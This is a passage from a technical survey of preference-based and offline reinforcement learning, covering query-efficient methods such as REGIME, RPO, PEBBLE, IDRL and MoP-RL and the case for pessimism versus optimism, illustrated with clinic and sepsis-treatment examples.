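A further variant reduces κ by having the person compare two possible actions in one state instead of two whole trajectories. κ then depends on how much a single action can lower the return, not on how far apart the returns of two trajectories can be. If returns can differ by 10 but no single mistake lowers the return by more than 1, κ falls from 22,000 to 5.1. However, the person must judge each action as if every later decision were optimal. A clinician comparing antibiotics with vasopressors for a patient must therefore foresee the effects of both, whereas comparing two finished charts requires no prediction.

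### What exploration costs

REGIME saves human effort by exploring the whole environment, including parts irrelevant to good behaviour. Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs about H⁵|S|²|A|/ε² episodes. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents a method that more directly reduces the error in every policy's value under every reward function, which cuts the number of episodes by a factor of H. A 2021 algorithm by Ménard and colleagues cuts it by another factor of H, and Ridel and Cohen prove that this is essentially the best possible when the dynamics can change from step to step.

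When the dynamics don't change over time, as in the sepsis simulator, Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of H²|S|²|A|/ε² episodes. For the simulator, this comes to about 100 billion episodes at an accuracy of 0.25, where returns can reach 20. A learner that already knew the reward would need fewer episodes by a factor of |S|, which is 1,440 here. The bound applies to the hardest problems of that size, in which an action can lead to a large share of all the states. In the simulator, each drug affects a few readings in a regular way, and a method that exploited this would need far less data.

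Ridel and Cohen also show that the extra factor of |S| largely disappears if the reward is chosen from a limited list fixed in advance. Their result does not directly cover REGIME, which allows any weights on the features.

The larger problem in medicine is that exploration can require putting patients in dangerous states. To explore a state with dangerously low blood pressure and oxygen, Jin and colleagues' algorithm searches for the treatment most likely to cause that state, then tries every action there. This is harmless in a simulator or a computer game, but it is unacceptable with patients and may be expensive with a physical robot.

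Like PbOP and *Dueling RL*, REGIME has to search for the most informative pair of policies, which is computationally hard. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) point out that this requires maximizing a convex function, which is NP-hard in general, and that knowing the dynamics does not make it tractable. Zhan and colleagues report no experiments.

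### Random rewards and batched queries

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the search over pairs. Their basic algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), adds noise to the fitted reward weights and compares each new policy with the previous one, much as PR-LSVI does.

Unlike PR-LSVI, RPO passes each random reward to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds a good policy for it, so the dynamics need not be linear. Its regret after T rounds is of order √(κd³T), compared with d³√(κT) in Wu and Sun's bound. A second version draws the weights around zero instead of around the estimate, so it explores without regard to performance. It needs about κd³/ε² queries for a suboptimality of ε. REGIME's bound of κ²d²/ε² is κ/d times as large, ignoring other factors, so RPO has the better bound when κ exceeds d, which can happen when comparisons can be very lopsided and there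 are few features.

In these bounds, T is the number of comparison rounds. It doesn't include the episodes that the reinforcement learning algorithm uses to find a policy in each round, and there may be far more of those.

RPO still needs a person in every round. The improved version, LRPO-OD, borrows from *experimental design*, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements before taking them. It works in batches:

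1. The learner collects trajectory pairs without asking about them, until the determinant of Σ would have grown by a factor of 1 + C if it had asked about them all. The determinant measures how much the comparisons narrow down the weights.
2. It goes back to the Σ from the start of the batch and selects pairs one at a time, each time taking the one that increases the determinant most. It may select the same pair more than once.
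3. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair once would have given, or when it has used up as many queries as there are pairs.
4. People answer the selected queries in parallel, and the learner refits the reward.

Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀΣ⁻¹x, so step 2 uses REGIME's score. In the example with plans A, B and C, the determinant goes from 1 to 17 and then to 94. But LRPO-OD searches a finite list of trajectories it already has, which is easy, whereas REGIME searches all possible policies.

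Batching multiplies the regret bound by only √(1 + C), and the number of batches grows with the logarithm of T. With ten features, C = 1 and the other constants near 1, there are at most about 100 batches in 10,000 rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe theirs is the first online preference-based method that allows parallel queries, although REGIME already collects all its answers in one batch. Their method does not guarantee fewer queries, and the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues rules out such a guarantee in the worst case at this level of regret.

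Only experiments can therefore show whether the selection helps in practice. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The task's built-in reward function generated the answers. Training lasted 30 rounds with five trajectory pairs each, so RPO made 150 queries. Over ten runs, RPO and both batched versions (with and without the selection step) performed about as well as PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD performed best and needed clearly fewer queries than the others. The pure-exploration versions did badly during training, as expected, but their final policies were also competitive.

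For comparison, the PPO baseline used the true reward 4.9 million times. This comparison overstates the saving, because the preference learners also ran PPO, for 30 steps in each of the 30 rounds. The baseline figure seems to correspond to 50 PPO steps in total. If each step used the same amount of data, RPO needed about 18 times as much interaction with the simulator. The extra interaction is worthwhile when simulations are easy to run and people's time is limited.

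The experiments also used an amount of randomness set by hand instead of the value in the theorems, so the guarantees do not strictly apply. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple control tasks with synthetic answers, and they did not compare their algorithms with REGIME or PbOP.

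## Practical methods that query while they act (PEBBLE, IDRL and MoP-RL)

PbOP, REGIME and related methods have theoretical guarantees but few experiments. A separate line of work, which started earlier, trains neural networks in robot simulators and computer games without such guarantees. These methods also query a person while they act, but they differ in what they need the environment for.

### The common loop

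*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that many later methods follow. It uses the generic loop of acting, querying and refitting, with neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. A person compares one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent trajectories, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards the model predicts.

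The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the answers. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show. Each network predicts which clip the person will prefer, and the program keeps the pairs whose predictions vary most, which is the simplest form of uncertainty-based selection. For example, if the networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 for another, the program chooses the first pair.

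On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a reward function, from 900 answers in under an hour. However, on some tasks the selection rule did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The method assumes that the agent can gather a lot of experience at little expense. Each Atari run lasted 50 million steps and used 5,500 human answers, so people saw about half a percent of the experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, at 2017 prices, a day's computing cost about $25 and 5,000 answers cost about $36.

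They also tried collecting all the answers at the start of training. The reward model then learned only from early behaviour, and its predictions became unreliable as the policy changed. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The dynamics were not the difficulty, because the policy could still act without limit. This setup is "offline" only in Chen and colleagues' sense.

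### PEBBLE

An untrained policy moves almost at random, so its clips are hard to judge and all look alike. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore starts with an exploration phase without any queries. During this phase, the reward is the logarithm of the distance between the learner's current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited, which draws it towards unfamiliar states. The phase resembles REGIME's reward-free exploration, but it lasts only 10,000 steps and does not guarantee an accurate model.

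PEBBLE also reuses old experience by storing every transition and recalculating all the predicted rewards whenever the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience, because rewards computed with an earlier model would be out of date.

With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more answers. PEBBLE also taught a backflip with 50 queries, compared with 900 for the original 2017 method. The researchers answered the queries themselves in both backflip experiments, so this comparison is only rough.

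By default, PEBBLE picks pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to 0.5. This avoids lopsided comparisons, but it would give the best possible score to two identical clips, which make a useless query. Selecting pairs on which the networks disagree avoids this problem, because every network predicts 0.5 for identical clips. Both rules beat random selection on a four-legged robot, but neither helped on two simpler robots.

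The disagreement can also guide the policy's actions. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) train PEBBLE's policy on the ensemble's average reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple shrinks during training. This optimism about the reward helps because the learner can visit uncertain states and then query a person about them. On a drawer-opening task with 5,000 queries, the success rate rose from 94% to 99%. On a door-unlocking task with 2,500 queries, it rose from 64% to 80%, but this is weak evidence because the standard deviations across five runs were 40 points or more.

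### When a query says nothing about the best policy

Uncertainty-based selection tries to remove all uncertainty about the reward, including uncertainty that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best. Both collect a cherry and neither collects a pear, so the choice between them depends only on an apple and some corn. Asking for a rating of every item takes four queries, but asking about the apple and the corn is enough.

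The same holds for comparisons. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, and the robot's beliefs about the four values are independent. The variance is 4 for the cherry and the pear, and 1 for the apple and the corn.

| Query | Variance of the difference in value | What the answer says about the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry or pear? | 8 | Nothing |
| Cherry or apple? | 5 | A little, through the apple |
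| Apple or corn? | 2 | Which route is better |

Uncertainty-based selection chooses the cherry and the pear. The robot would learn more about the person's tastes from a reliable answer to this query than to any other in the table, but it would still not know where to go. Policy-based selection chooses the apple and the corn instead.

### IDRL, step by step

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) turns this into a procedure. The learner represents its beliefs as a probability distribution over reward functions, and then repeats the following steps:

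1. It draws several reward functions from the distribution and trains a policy for each. These are the candidates for the best policy.
2. It runs each candidate to estimate f, the expected number of visits to every state.
3. It finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. From a pool of possible queries, it picks the one whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most.
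5. It queries the person and updates the distribution.

At the end, the learner trains a policy on the average reward function. If the beliefs are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, the uncertainty in step 3 is the variance

vᵀ C v, where v = f₁ − f₂.

With the items in the order cherry, pear, apple, corn, the two routes give v = (0, 0, 1, −1), and the variance is 1 + 1 = 2. The cherry and the pear don't contribute to the variance because their entries are zero. In step 4, a query about the cherry would leave the variance at 2, while learning the apple's exact value would reduce it to 1.

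Lindner and colleagues measure the difference in return between policies rather than asking which policy is best, because it doesn't matter which of two almost equally good policies the learner picks.

REGIME scores pairs of policies with nearly the same formula, but without using the person's answers. After selecting two policies, IDRL can use any query that helps to distinguish them, including a rating of a single state, whereas PbOP has to show trajectories from both to the person.

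IDRL needs the environment to train the candidates, count their visits and, in most of the experiments, produce clips for queries. Lindner and colleagues explicitly assume that this takes few resources. The zeros in v also depend on the dynamics. If IDRL wrongly treated the pear as out of reach, it would never query the person about it. This matters for later work that uses IDRL as a baseline on recorded data.

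### What the IDRL experiments found

The clearest results come from a task in which a simulated robot has to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program answered the queries by using the true reward to rate clips, not compare them. The table gives the shortfall in return after 20 queries, relative to a policy trained on the true reward.

| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
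|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most informative about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates trained once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates retrained 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Uncertainty-based selection did no better than random selection, because it spread its queries along the whole corridor. IDRL first chose clips near the starting point and moved on as its candidate policies learned to travel further. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, and in smaller test environments it was usually less accurate, even though the policy was better. With frequent retraining, IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time per run, compared with two or three for the other selection rules.

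The results were less consistent with neural-network reward models and 1,400 comparisons on eight standard robot tasks. On average, IDRL learned faster than random or uncertainty-based selection. It was clearly better on the one-legged hopper, about equal on the two-legged walker and worse than random selection on the "half-cheetah". Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the half-cheetah result, because that was the only task on which Lindner and colleagues had tuned IDRL's settings. They suspect that much of the variation comes from which clips are available for queries.

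A reward model trained this way may also be of little use in a different environment. If someone moves the walls, the best route might pass the pear, whose value the robot never learned. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose what the reward model must get right, such as the ranking of trajectories in the place where the robot will work. The method picks the query expected to bring the remaining plausible reward functions into closest agreement by that measure. It doesn't require training a policy for each reward function, and the paper reports gains of up to 85% over uncertainty-based selection when the reward model is used in a new setting.

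### MoP-RL: queries from a learned model

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduces MoP-RL, which aims to reduce the number of real interactions. MoP-RL first explores the environment, using random actions or a bonus for unfamiliar states. It then fits a neural network that predicts how each action changes the state, and uses this transition model in three ways.

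The first is optional pre-training of the reward model from a few imperfect demonstrations. The program trains a policy to imitate them and runs it in the transition model with varying amounts of random noise. It then assumes that less noise means better behaviour, which gives it comparisons without querying a person or acting in the environment.

The second is planning. At each step, the program samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each leads and scores the results with the reward model. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out only the first action of the final plan, and the program plans again from the state the robot actually reached.

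The third is making queries. Planning already produces many simulated rollouts, from poor early guesses to refined final ones. At one random moment in each episode, the program saves some rollouts from every round of the search. It then picks the pairs with the highest *information gain*, which is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. If one reward network predicts a 0.9 chance that the person prefers the first rollout and another predicts 0.1, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For two identical rollouts it is 1 − 1 = 0, so this rule avoids the flaw in PEBBLE's default. The selection is still based on uncertainty, although the planner tends to supply rollouts that the current reward model scores highly.

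### How many interactions it saves

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, giving both the same number of queries on each task. The table shows the number of episodes in the real environment, which was simulated here. The MoP-RL runs in the table used no demonstrations.

| Task and method | Exploration | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
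| Maze seen as images, PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze seen as images, MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch, PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward −46.1 |
| Scratching an itch, MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward −26.9 |

The saving claimed for MoP-RL on the simple maze counts only training episodes, of which it needs 30 to PEBBLE's 200. When exploration is included, MoP-RL needs more episodes, 1,030 to PEBBLE's 350. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot can reuse its transition model for each new user. If PEBBLE's exploration data can also be reused, the two methods need the same total number of episodes for five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer for more than five.

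On the image maze, MoP-RL did better with fewer episodes in total, and ten demonstrations raised its success rate to 69%. On the itch task, it achieved a higher reward but used about ten times as many episodes overall, so the result doesn't show which method is more efficient. The tests were small, with 16 runs for each maze result and four for each itch result. A program supplied the answers, making no mistakes and skipping close comparisons.

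Learning from transitions can also reduce the number of answers people need to give. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) first train a network on how states and actions follow one another, then use what it learned to build the reward model. On three walking and running tasks, their method needed 50 answers to reach the performance that existing methods reached with 500.

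### Why a learned model does not make a method offline

MoP-RL can make queries without acting, but it still needs the environment to collect data for its transition model, and its robot acts in every episode while the algorithm learns the person's preferences. In the published algorithm, the transition model stays fixed after the exploration phase. The algorithm uses new experience to update the exploration bonus and to give the planner the robot's true state after each action. The designers could easily also refit the model to the new transitions, or explore further where its predictions are poor.

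Suppose the dynamics model wrongly predicts a gap in one of the maze's walls. The planner searches for the highest predicted reward, so it is likely to find a shortcut through the gap. A person who sees this simulated rollout will prefer it because it reaches the goal sooner. The person's answer is honest and the reward model correctly gives the route a high score, so further queries will not reveal the mistake. A robot that tries the shortcut hits the wall, and refitting the dynamics model to that one transition can remove the gap. If the learner has only old recordings in which nobody drove at that wall, the gap stays. Pace and colleagues generate simulated rollouts from offline data, so they need another way to guard against such errors.

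Methods without a transition model also depend on this kind of correction. PEBBLE learns from stored transitions and estimates the future reward of each action directly. If it overestimates an action, the policy tries it, the result goes into the store and the estimate falls. With a fixed store, the policy would keep choosing the action and no new result would correct the estimate.

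## Why fixed data call for pessimism about dynamics and exploration does not

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that a learner with only fixed data cannot correct its overestimates, which build up during training because each round computes new value estimates from old ones.

A 2019 experiment by Kumar and colleagues illustrates this. A standard algorithm learned to control the simulated half-cheetah from fixed data. The policy's return rose at first, then fell sharply as training continued. More data of the same kind did not generally prevent the fall, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

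The experiment shows only that an offline learner needs some protection. Splitting the suboptimality into three parts shows why that protection should be pessimism and why an online learner can safely do the opposite.

### Three differences

Let V(π) be a policy's true expected return and V̂(π) the learner's estimate of it, including any bonus or penalty. For now the reward is known, so only the transition dynamics are uncertain. With π\* as the best policy and π̂ as the policy that maximizes V̂, the suboptimality is

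V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle difference is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The learner can therefore do worse than the best policy only if it underestimates that policy or overestimates the one it chooses.

An optimistic learner never underestimates a policy's true return, including that of the best policy, as long as its confidence set contains the true dynamics. It may still overestimate the return of π̂, but it runs π̂ in the next episode and so collects data where its estimate is wrong. PbOP's regret bound relies on this argument.

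A pessimistic learner's estimates are all at or below the true return, so it never overestimates the policy it chooses, but it may underestimate the best policy. Acting in the environment would not reliably fix that error, because a learner tends not to run policies it underestimates. With fixed data, the size of the error depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

If the learner has explored everything thoroughly, both errors are small, so it needs neither a bonus nor a penalty. This applies to REGIME, because its exploration guarantee covers every policy in the class.

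Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) derive nearly the same three parts in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They call the overestimate of the chosen policy "spurious correlation", because the choice and the estimate depend on the same data. An estimate that is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance is therefore too high on average for the policy with the highest estimate. They call the error on the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty", and prove that no algorithm can eliminate it.

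### One good treatment and fifty poor ones

Suppose a clinic has records of 51 treatments for the same complaint. One treatment works with probability 0.6 and appears 1,000 times. Each of the other 50 works with probability 0.2 and appears twice. The learner is given the reward, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and has to estimate only each treatment's probability of success.

Each poor treatment has a 0.2² = 0.04 probability of succeeding both times it is tried. The probability that at least one of the fifty does so is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. A *greedy* learner, which picks the treatment with the highest estimated success rate, then prefers that treatment to the good one, whose success rate is about 60%. With no new data, it never changes this choice. Averaged over possible datasets, the treatment it chooses works 25% of the time.

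Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for each success rate. For all 51 margins to hold at once with probability 95%, the margin after n observations is

w(n) = √(log(2 · 51/0.05) / (2n)) ≈ √(3.81/n).

The margin is 0.06 for the good treatment and 1.38 for the others. The larger margin is wider than the whole range of possible rates, so two observations give almost no information about a treatment's rate. The table shows the scores when the good treatment's recorded rate is exactly 0.6.

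| Rule | Good treatment | Poor one, 2 of 2 successes | Poor one, 0 of 2 successes | Offline choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (average) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Poor, 87% of the time |
| Optimistic (average plus margin) | 0.66 | 2.38 | 1.38 | Always poor |
| Pessimistic (average minus margin) | 0.54 | −0.38 | −1.38 | Good |

Offline, the optimist does even worse than the greedy learner, because it prefers any barely known treatment to the good one. If it can treat new patients, however, it tries the poor treatments, and their margins shrink and their scores fall. The score of a poor treatment with a typical record drops below the good one's 0.66 after about 18 tries in total. As the learner repeats the good treatment, that treatment's score falls towards 0.6, so in the long run each poor treatment needs about 24 tries. An unlucky run could take longer, up to about 95 tries if all the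 margins hold. After that, the optimist chooses correctly.

In this example even a greedy learner would recover if it could act, because two more failures would lower a record of two successes out of two to 50%. Greedy learning is not safe in general, though. If the good treatment had been the one with two observations, both could have been failures, and a greedy learner might never have tried it again. Optimism prevents this by keeping the treatment's score high until there is enough evidence.

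Spreading the data evenly can also replace pessimism. If the same 1,100 records were divided evenly, each treatment would have about 22, and the greedy learner would choose correctly more than nine times in ten. The need for pessimism therefore depends on what the data cover, not on who collected them. Levine and colleagues likewise note that when records come from a policy that acts completely at random, standard algorithms can perform well without any safeguard. One common safeguard, which keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, can even do harm there because it would force the learned policy to stay nearly random.

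### From one step to a whole trajectory

Treating sepsis takes up to 20 decisions, so an error in the transition model can affect a policy's estimated return at every step. The *telescoping lemma*, also called the simulation lemma, gives the total exactly. Let P be the true dynamics and P̂ the model. Let V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) be the return that the model predicts for policy π from state s′ at step h + 1 onwards. Then

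V̂(π) − V(π) = Σₕ E_π[ Σ_s′ (P̂(s′|sₕ,aₕ) − P(s′|sₕ,aₕ)) · V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where the first sum runs over the H steps of the episode and E_π averages over the states and actions that π visits in the real environment.

The proof uses a series of imaginary environments, where environment h follows the real dynamics for the first h transitions and the model for the rest. Environment 0 is the model, where π has return V̂(π), and environment H is the real environment, where π has return V(π). Environments h − 1 and h differ only in the h-th transition, and the effect of that difference on the return is the h-th term of the sum. Adding the terms cancels all the returns except the first and last.

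In the earlier example, the drug leads to a normal or a high heart rate with probability 0.5 each, but the model estimates these probabilities as 0.48 and 0.52. If the model predicts a future return of 0.8 after a normal heart rate and 0.3 after a high one, the error from this step is −0.02 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = −0.01. If the same error occurred at 20 transitions, the model would underestimate the policy's return by 0.2.

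If future returns lie between 0 and some maximum, each step adds at most half that maximum times ‖P̂ − P‖₁, the sum of the absolute errors in the transition probabilities, to the error in a policy's estimated value. Each model error is weighted by how often the policy takes the action in the state where the error occurs. A model can therefore be useless for reckless treatment plans and still evaluate a careful one accurately. For the same reason, good predictions for the doctors' own choices do not make the model reliable for a policy that departs from them.

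The lemma also holds in reverse, with the imaginary environments following the model first and the real dynamics afterwards. The average is then over the states and actions that π visits *in the model*, and the true future return replaces the predicted one. This version is useful offline because the learner can simulate any number of rollouts but cannot observe which states π would visit in the real environment.

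### What the records must cover

Jin, Yang and Wang's pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the future value and subtracts a penalty Γ that is at least as large as the likely error of this estimate. It then picks the action with the highest result. Optimistic exploration adds the same term as a bonus instead of subtracting it.

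If Γ does cover the errors, the suboptimality is at most

2 · Σₕ E_π\*[Γ(sₕ, aₕ)],

or twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. The same reasoning applied to the clinic bounds the loss by twice the good treatment's margin, about 0.12, even though the other fifty margins are huge. Poor records on bad treatments therefore do no harm, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance which records matter. The theorem itself doesn't assume good coverage, but without it the bound is too large to be useful.

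Zhan and colleagues measure coverage with a *transition concentrability coefficient*, which Pace and colleagues also use. In the notation above, it is

C_T = max over P′ of E_π\*[‖P − P′‖₁] / √(E_data[‖P − P′‖₁²]),

where P′ ranges over all the transition models the learner considers possible. The numerator is the average error of P′ along the best policy's path. The denominator is the root mean square of its error on the records. A large C_T means that some model could fit the records well and still be badly wrong about the best policy.

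Suppose P′ is wrong about only one state-action pair. The best policy spends a share p of its steps there, and the pair makes up a share q of the records. The size of the error cancels out, so the ratio is p/√q. With p = 5%, the ratio is 2.2 if the pair accounts for 100 of the 200,000 transitions in the sepsis records, 22 if it accounts for one, and infinite if it accounts for none. C_T is the largest such ratio over all possible models, so one gap in the records is enough to make it large.

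If the behaviour policy is optimal, C_T is at most 1. In general, C_T is at most the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a combination to how often the behaviour policy does. It can be much smaller when the model class has structure. For example, if a drug acts the same way in all patients with the same blood pressure under every model in the class, we can learn its effect on some of those patients from the records of others.

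The bound of Pace and colleagues on the suboptimality due to the dynamics is proportional to

H · R_max · C_T / √N,

where N is the number of recorded transitions. In the sepsis simulator, H is 20, R_max is 2 once returns start from 0, and N is at most 200,000, so this comes to about 0.09 · C_T, leaving out constants and a logarithm. A coefficient of 22 would give 1.97, almost the entire range of returns. If C_T doubles, the learner needs four times as many records to keep the same bound.

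### The penalty in practice

Finding the worst model in a confidence set for every policy is usually too hard to compute. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm practise in the transition model, but with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mirror-image lemma explains why this works. If λ · u is at least as large as the error from each single step, then the total penalty along a policy's simulated rollouts is at least as large as the overestimate of its return. The penalized return is therefore no higher than the true one, and the suboptimality is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would collect in the model.

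Pace and colleagues measure u by training several neural networks on different resamples of the records. They take the largest distance ‖T̂ᵢ − T̂ⱼ‖₁ between any two networks' predictions and multiply it by R_max. Suppose five networks predict a 0.48 to 0.52 chance of a normal heart rate after a common treatment, with a high heart rate as the only alternative. The largest distance is then 0.08. For a rare treatment, their predictions range from 0.2 to 0.9, so the largest distance is 1.4. With R_max = 1 and λ = 0.5, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.7, so using the rare treatment once cancels most of the reward a successful episode can bring.

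The guarantee holds only if disagreement reflects error. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) states the assumption behind such penalties, which is that a model becomes less accurate and more uncertain further from the recorded behaviour. But networks trained on similar records can share a mistake. If all five wrongly predict a gap in the maze wall, they agree, so the penalty is zero and the planner heads for the gap. The value of λ is also partly a guess, because the confidence margins in the theory contain constants that nobody can calculate for a real problem.

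### Where acting does not replace pessimism

In the clinic example, the optimistic learner must try each poor treatment on up to 22 new patients, or about 1,100 patients in all. Their chance of success is 0.2 instead of 0.6, so exploration causes about 440 additional failures. Levine and colleagues rule out using a partly trained policy on patients, and note that clinicians would find even a fully trained one difficult to accept.

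Exploration must also last long enough. If the clinic allowed only 100 new patients, the optimist could try each poor treatment twice more and would still favour them all. When exploration ends, the data are fixed, as they are for an offline learner. The learner should then choose the treatment with the highest lower bound, even if optimism guided its exploration.

An online learner also corrects its errors only when it updates its estimates. Suppose the clinic reviews its policy after every 1,000 patients. If a poor treatment happened to work for the only two patients who had received it, the clinic would give it to the next 1,000 and cause about 400 additional failures before the review. A learner that plans in a transition model has the same problem between updates. The robot, for example, learns that the maze's gap is false only by hitting the wall. An online learner may therefore still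 benefit from some pessimism about each policy it runs, particularly if a single failure is serious.

### When the dynamics are known

A learner that already knows the dynamics has no reason to be pessimistic about them. When a language model writes a response, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the same text with that token added. P̂ therefore equals P, so every term in the telescoping lemma is zero and no penalty is necessary, even if the learner has only old data. The same is true of the moves in a board game. It is not true of a whole conversation, because the next state includes another person's reply, which nobody can predict exactly.

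The reward may still be uncertain. A fitted reward function can overrate a kind of response that appears in few comparisons, just as the greedy learner overrates a treatment with two successes. If people will give no more answers, the learner cannot correct this error, as an offline learner cannot correct an error in the dynamics. Pessimism about the reward likewise protects against it.

The three differences thus apply to each unknown separately, depending on whether the learner can still gather data about it. If a learner has only old records but can query a person, it can correct its reward estimates but not its transition model. Pace and colleagues therefore combine optimism about the reward with pessimism about the dynamics when they choose queries. Once the queries run out, the reward data are fixed too, so their final policy penalizes both kinds of uncertainty.

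### The same worst case for all three rules

Pessimism was the right rule for the clinic because the records covered the good treatment well. Suppose instead that the treatment with 1,000 records works with probability 0.2 and the other fifty with probability 0.6. The pessimistic rule gives the well-known treatment a score of about 0.14, which is higher than any other treatment can score, so it chooses the only poor treatment. The optimistic rule is certain to choose a good one. Each rule loses 0.4 in one version of the clinic and nothing in the other.

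Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, turn this symmetry into a theorem. They study choices between actions with no further steps, and rules that pick the action with the highest

average reward + α/√n,

where n is the number of observations of that action. A positive α is optimistic, a negative one is pessimistic and zero is greedy. If the numbers of observations are fixed and the rewards are as unfavourable as possible, all these rules are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, provided α is not too large in either direction. In other words, no rule has a much better worst case.

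However, we can conclude little about the clinic from the theorem. The worst-case loss depends mainly on the actions with the fewest observations, and here those have only two observations each. With these counts, the upper bound on the loss is above 12, although no rule can lose more than 1. The rules are equal in the worst case because each can fail badly, which is no reason to be indifferent between them in a particular case.

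Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best in every individual case. For any rule, there are problems on which it loses arbitrarily many times as much as another minimax-optimal rule. They then compare what each rule needs to do well:

- The pessimist needs one good action with many observations.
- The optimist needs many observations of every action that is worse than some good one.
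- The greedy learner needs both.

The pessimistic algorithm's condition is usually easier to meet. If five of ten actions, picked at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one observation each, the pessimistic algorithm has a better guarantee than the optimistic one with probability at least 99.6%. In simulations of actual losses, pessimism also did better on nearly all problems when there were many actions. The pessimistic algorithm can choose the best of several actions with plenty of data, whereas the optimistic one chooses an action with almost none. Doctors presumably choose treatments better than at random, which should favour pessimism further.

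This seems to conflict with Jin, Yang and Wang, who describe pessimism as minimax optimal and their policy as the best any learner could achieve from the data, but the two papers use different standards. Jin, Yang and Wang judge a learner by how well the data cover the best policy, so they excuse a large loss when coverage is poor. Xiao and colleagues show that a similar standard singles out pessimism in their own setting. When they divide each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, the pessimistic rule's ratio stays within a logarithmic factor, while the other two rules' ratios can be far larger. They present this as a description of when pessimism helps, not as proof that everyone should adopt it.

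Pessimism is therefore a good rule if the records probably contain good behaviour, as a competent hospital's do, and a poor one if they come mostly from bad decisions.

### Averaging over models instead of assuming the worst

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question pessimism more directly. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 transition models on the records and searches for the policy with the highest *average* return across them, with no penalty for disagreement between the models. The policy can base each action on the whole episode so far, so it can infer during use which model fits.

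The NEUBAY paper illustrates the idea with 100 decisions between two actions. The records contain only the first action, which succeeds half the time. A learner with a sufficiently large penalty for uncertainty always chooses the first action. NEUBAY tries the second action briefly and then settles on the better of the two. It loses a few successes if the second action is worse, but gains on most of the remaining decisions if that action is much better.

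This learner still explores, but later than usual. Its overestimates do little harm because it can correct them by acting, as an online learner does. To do this, it must be allowed to experiment after training and have enough steps to benefit from the results. Treating a patient with sepsis involves at most 20 decisions, and a bad one can end the episode.

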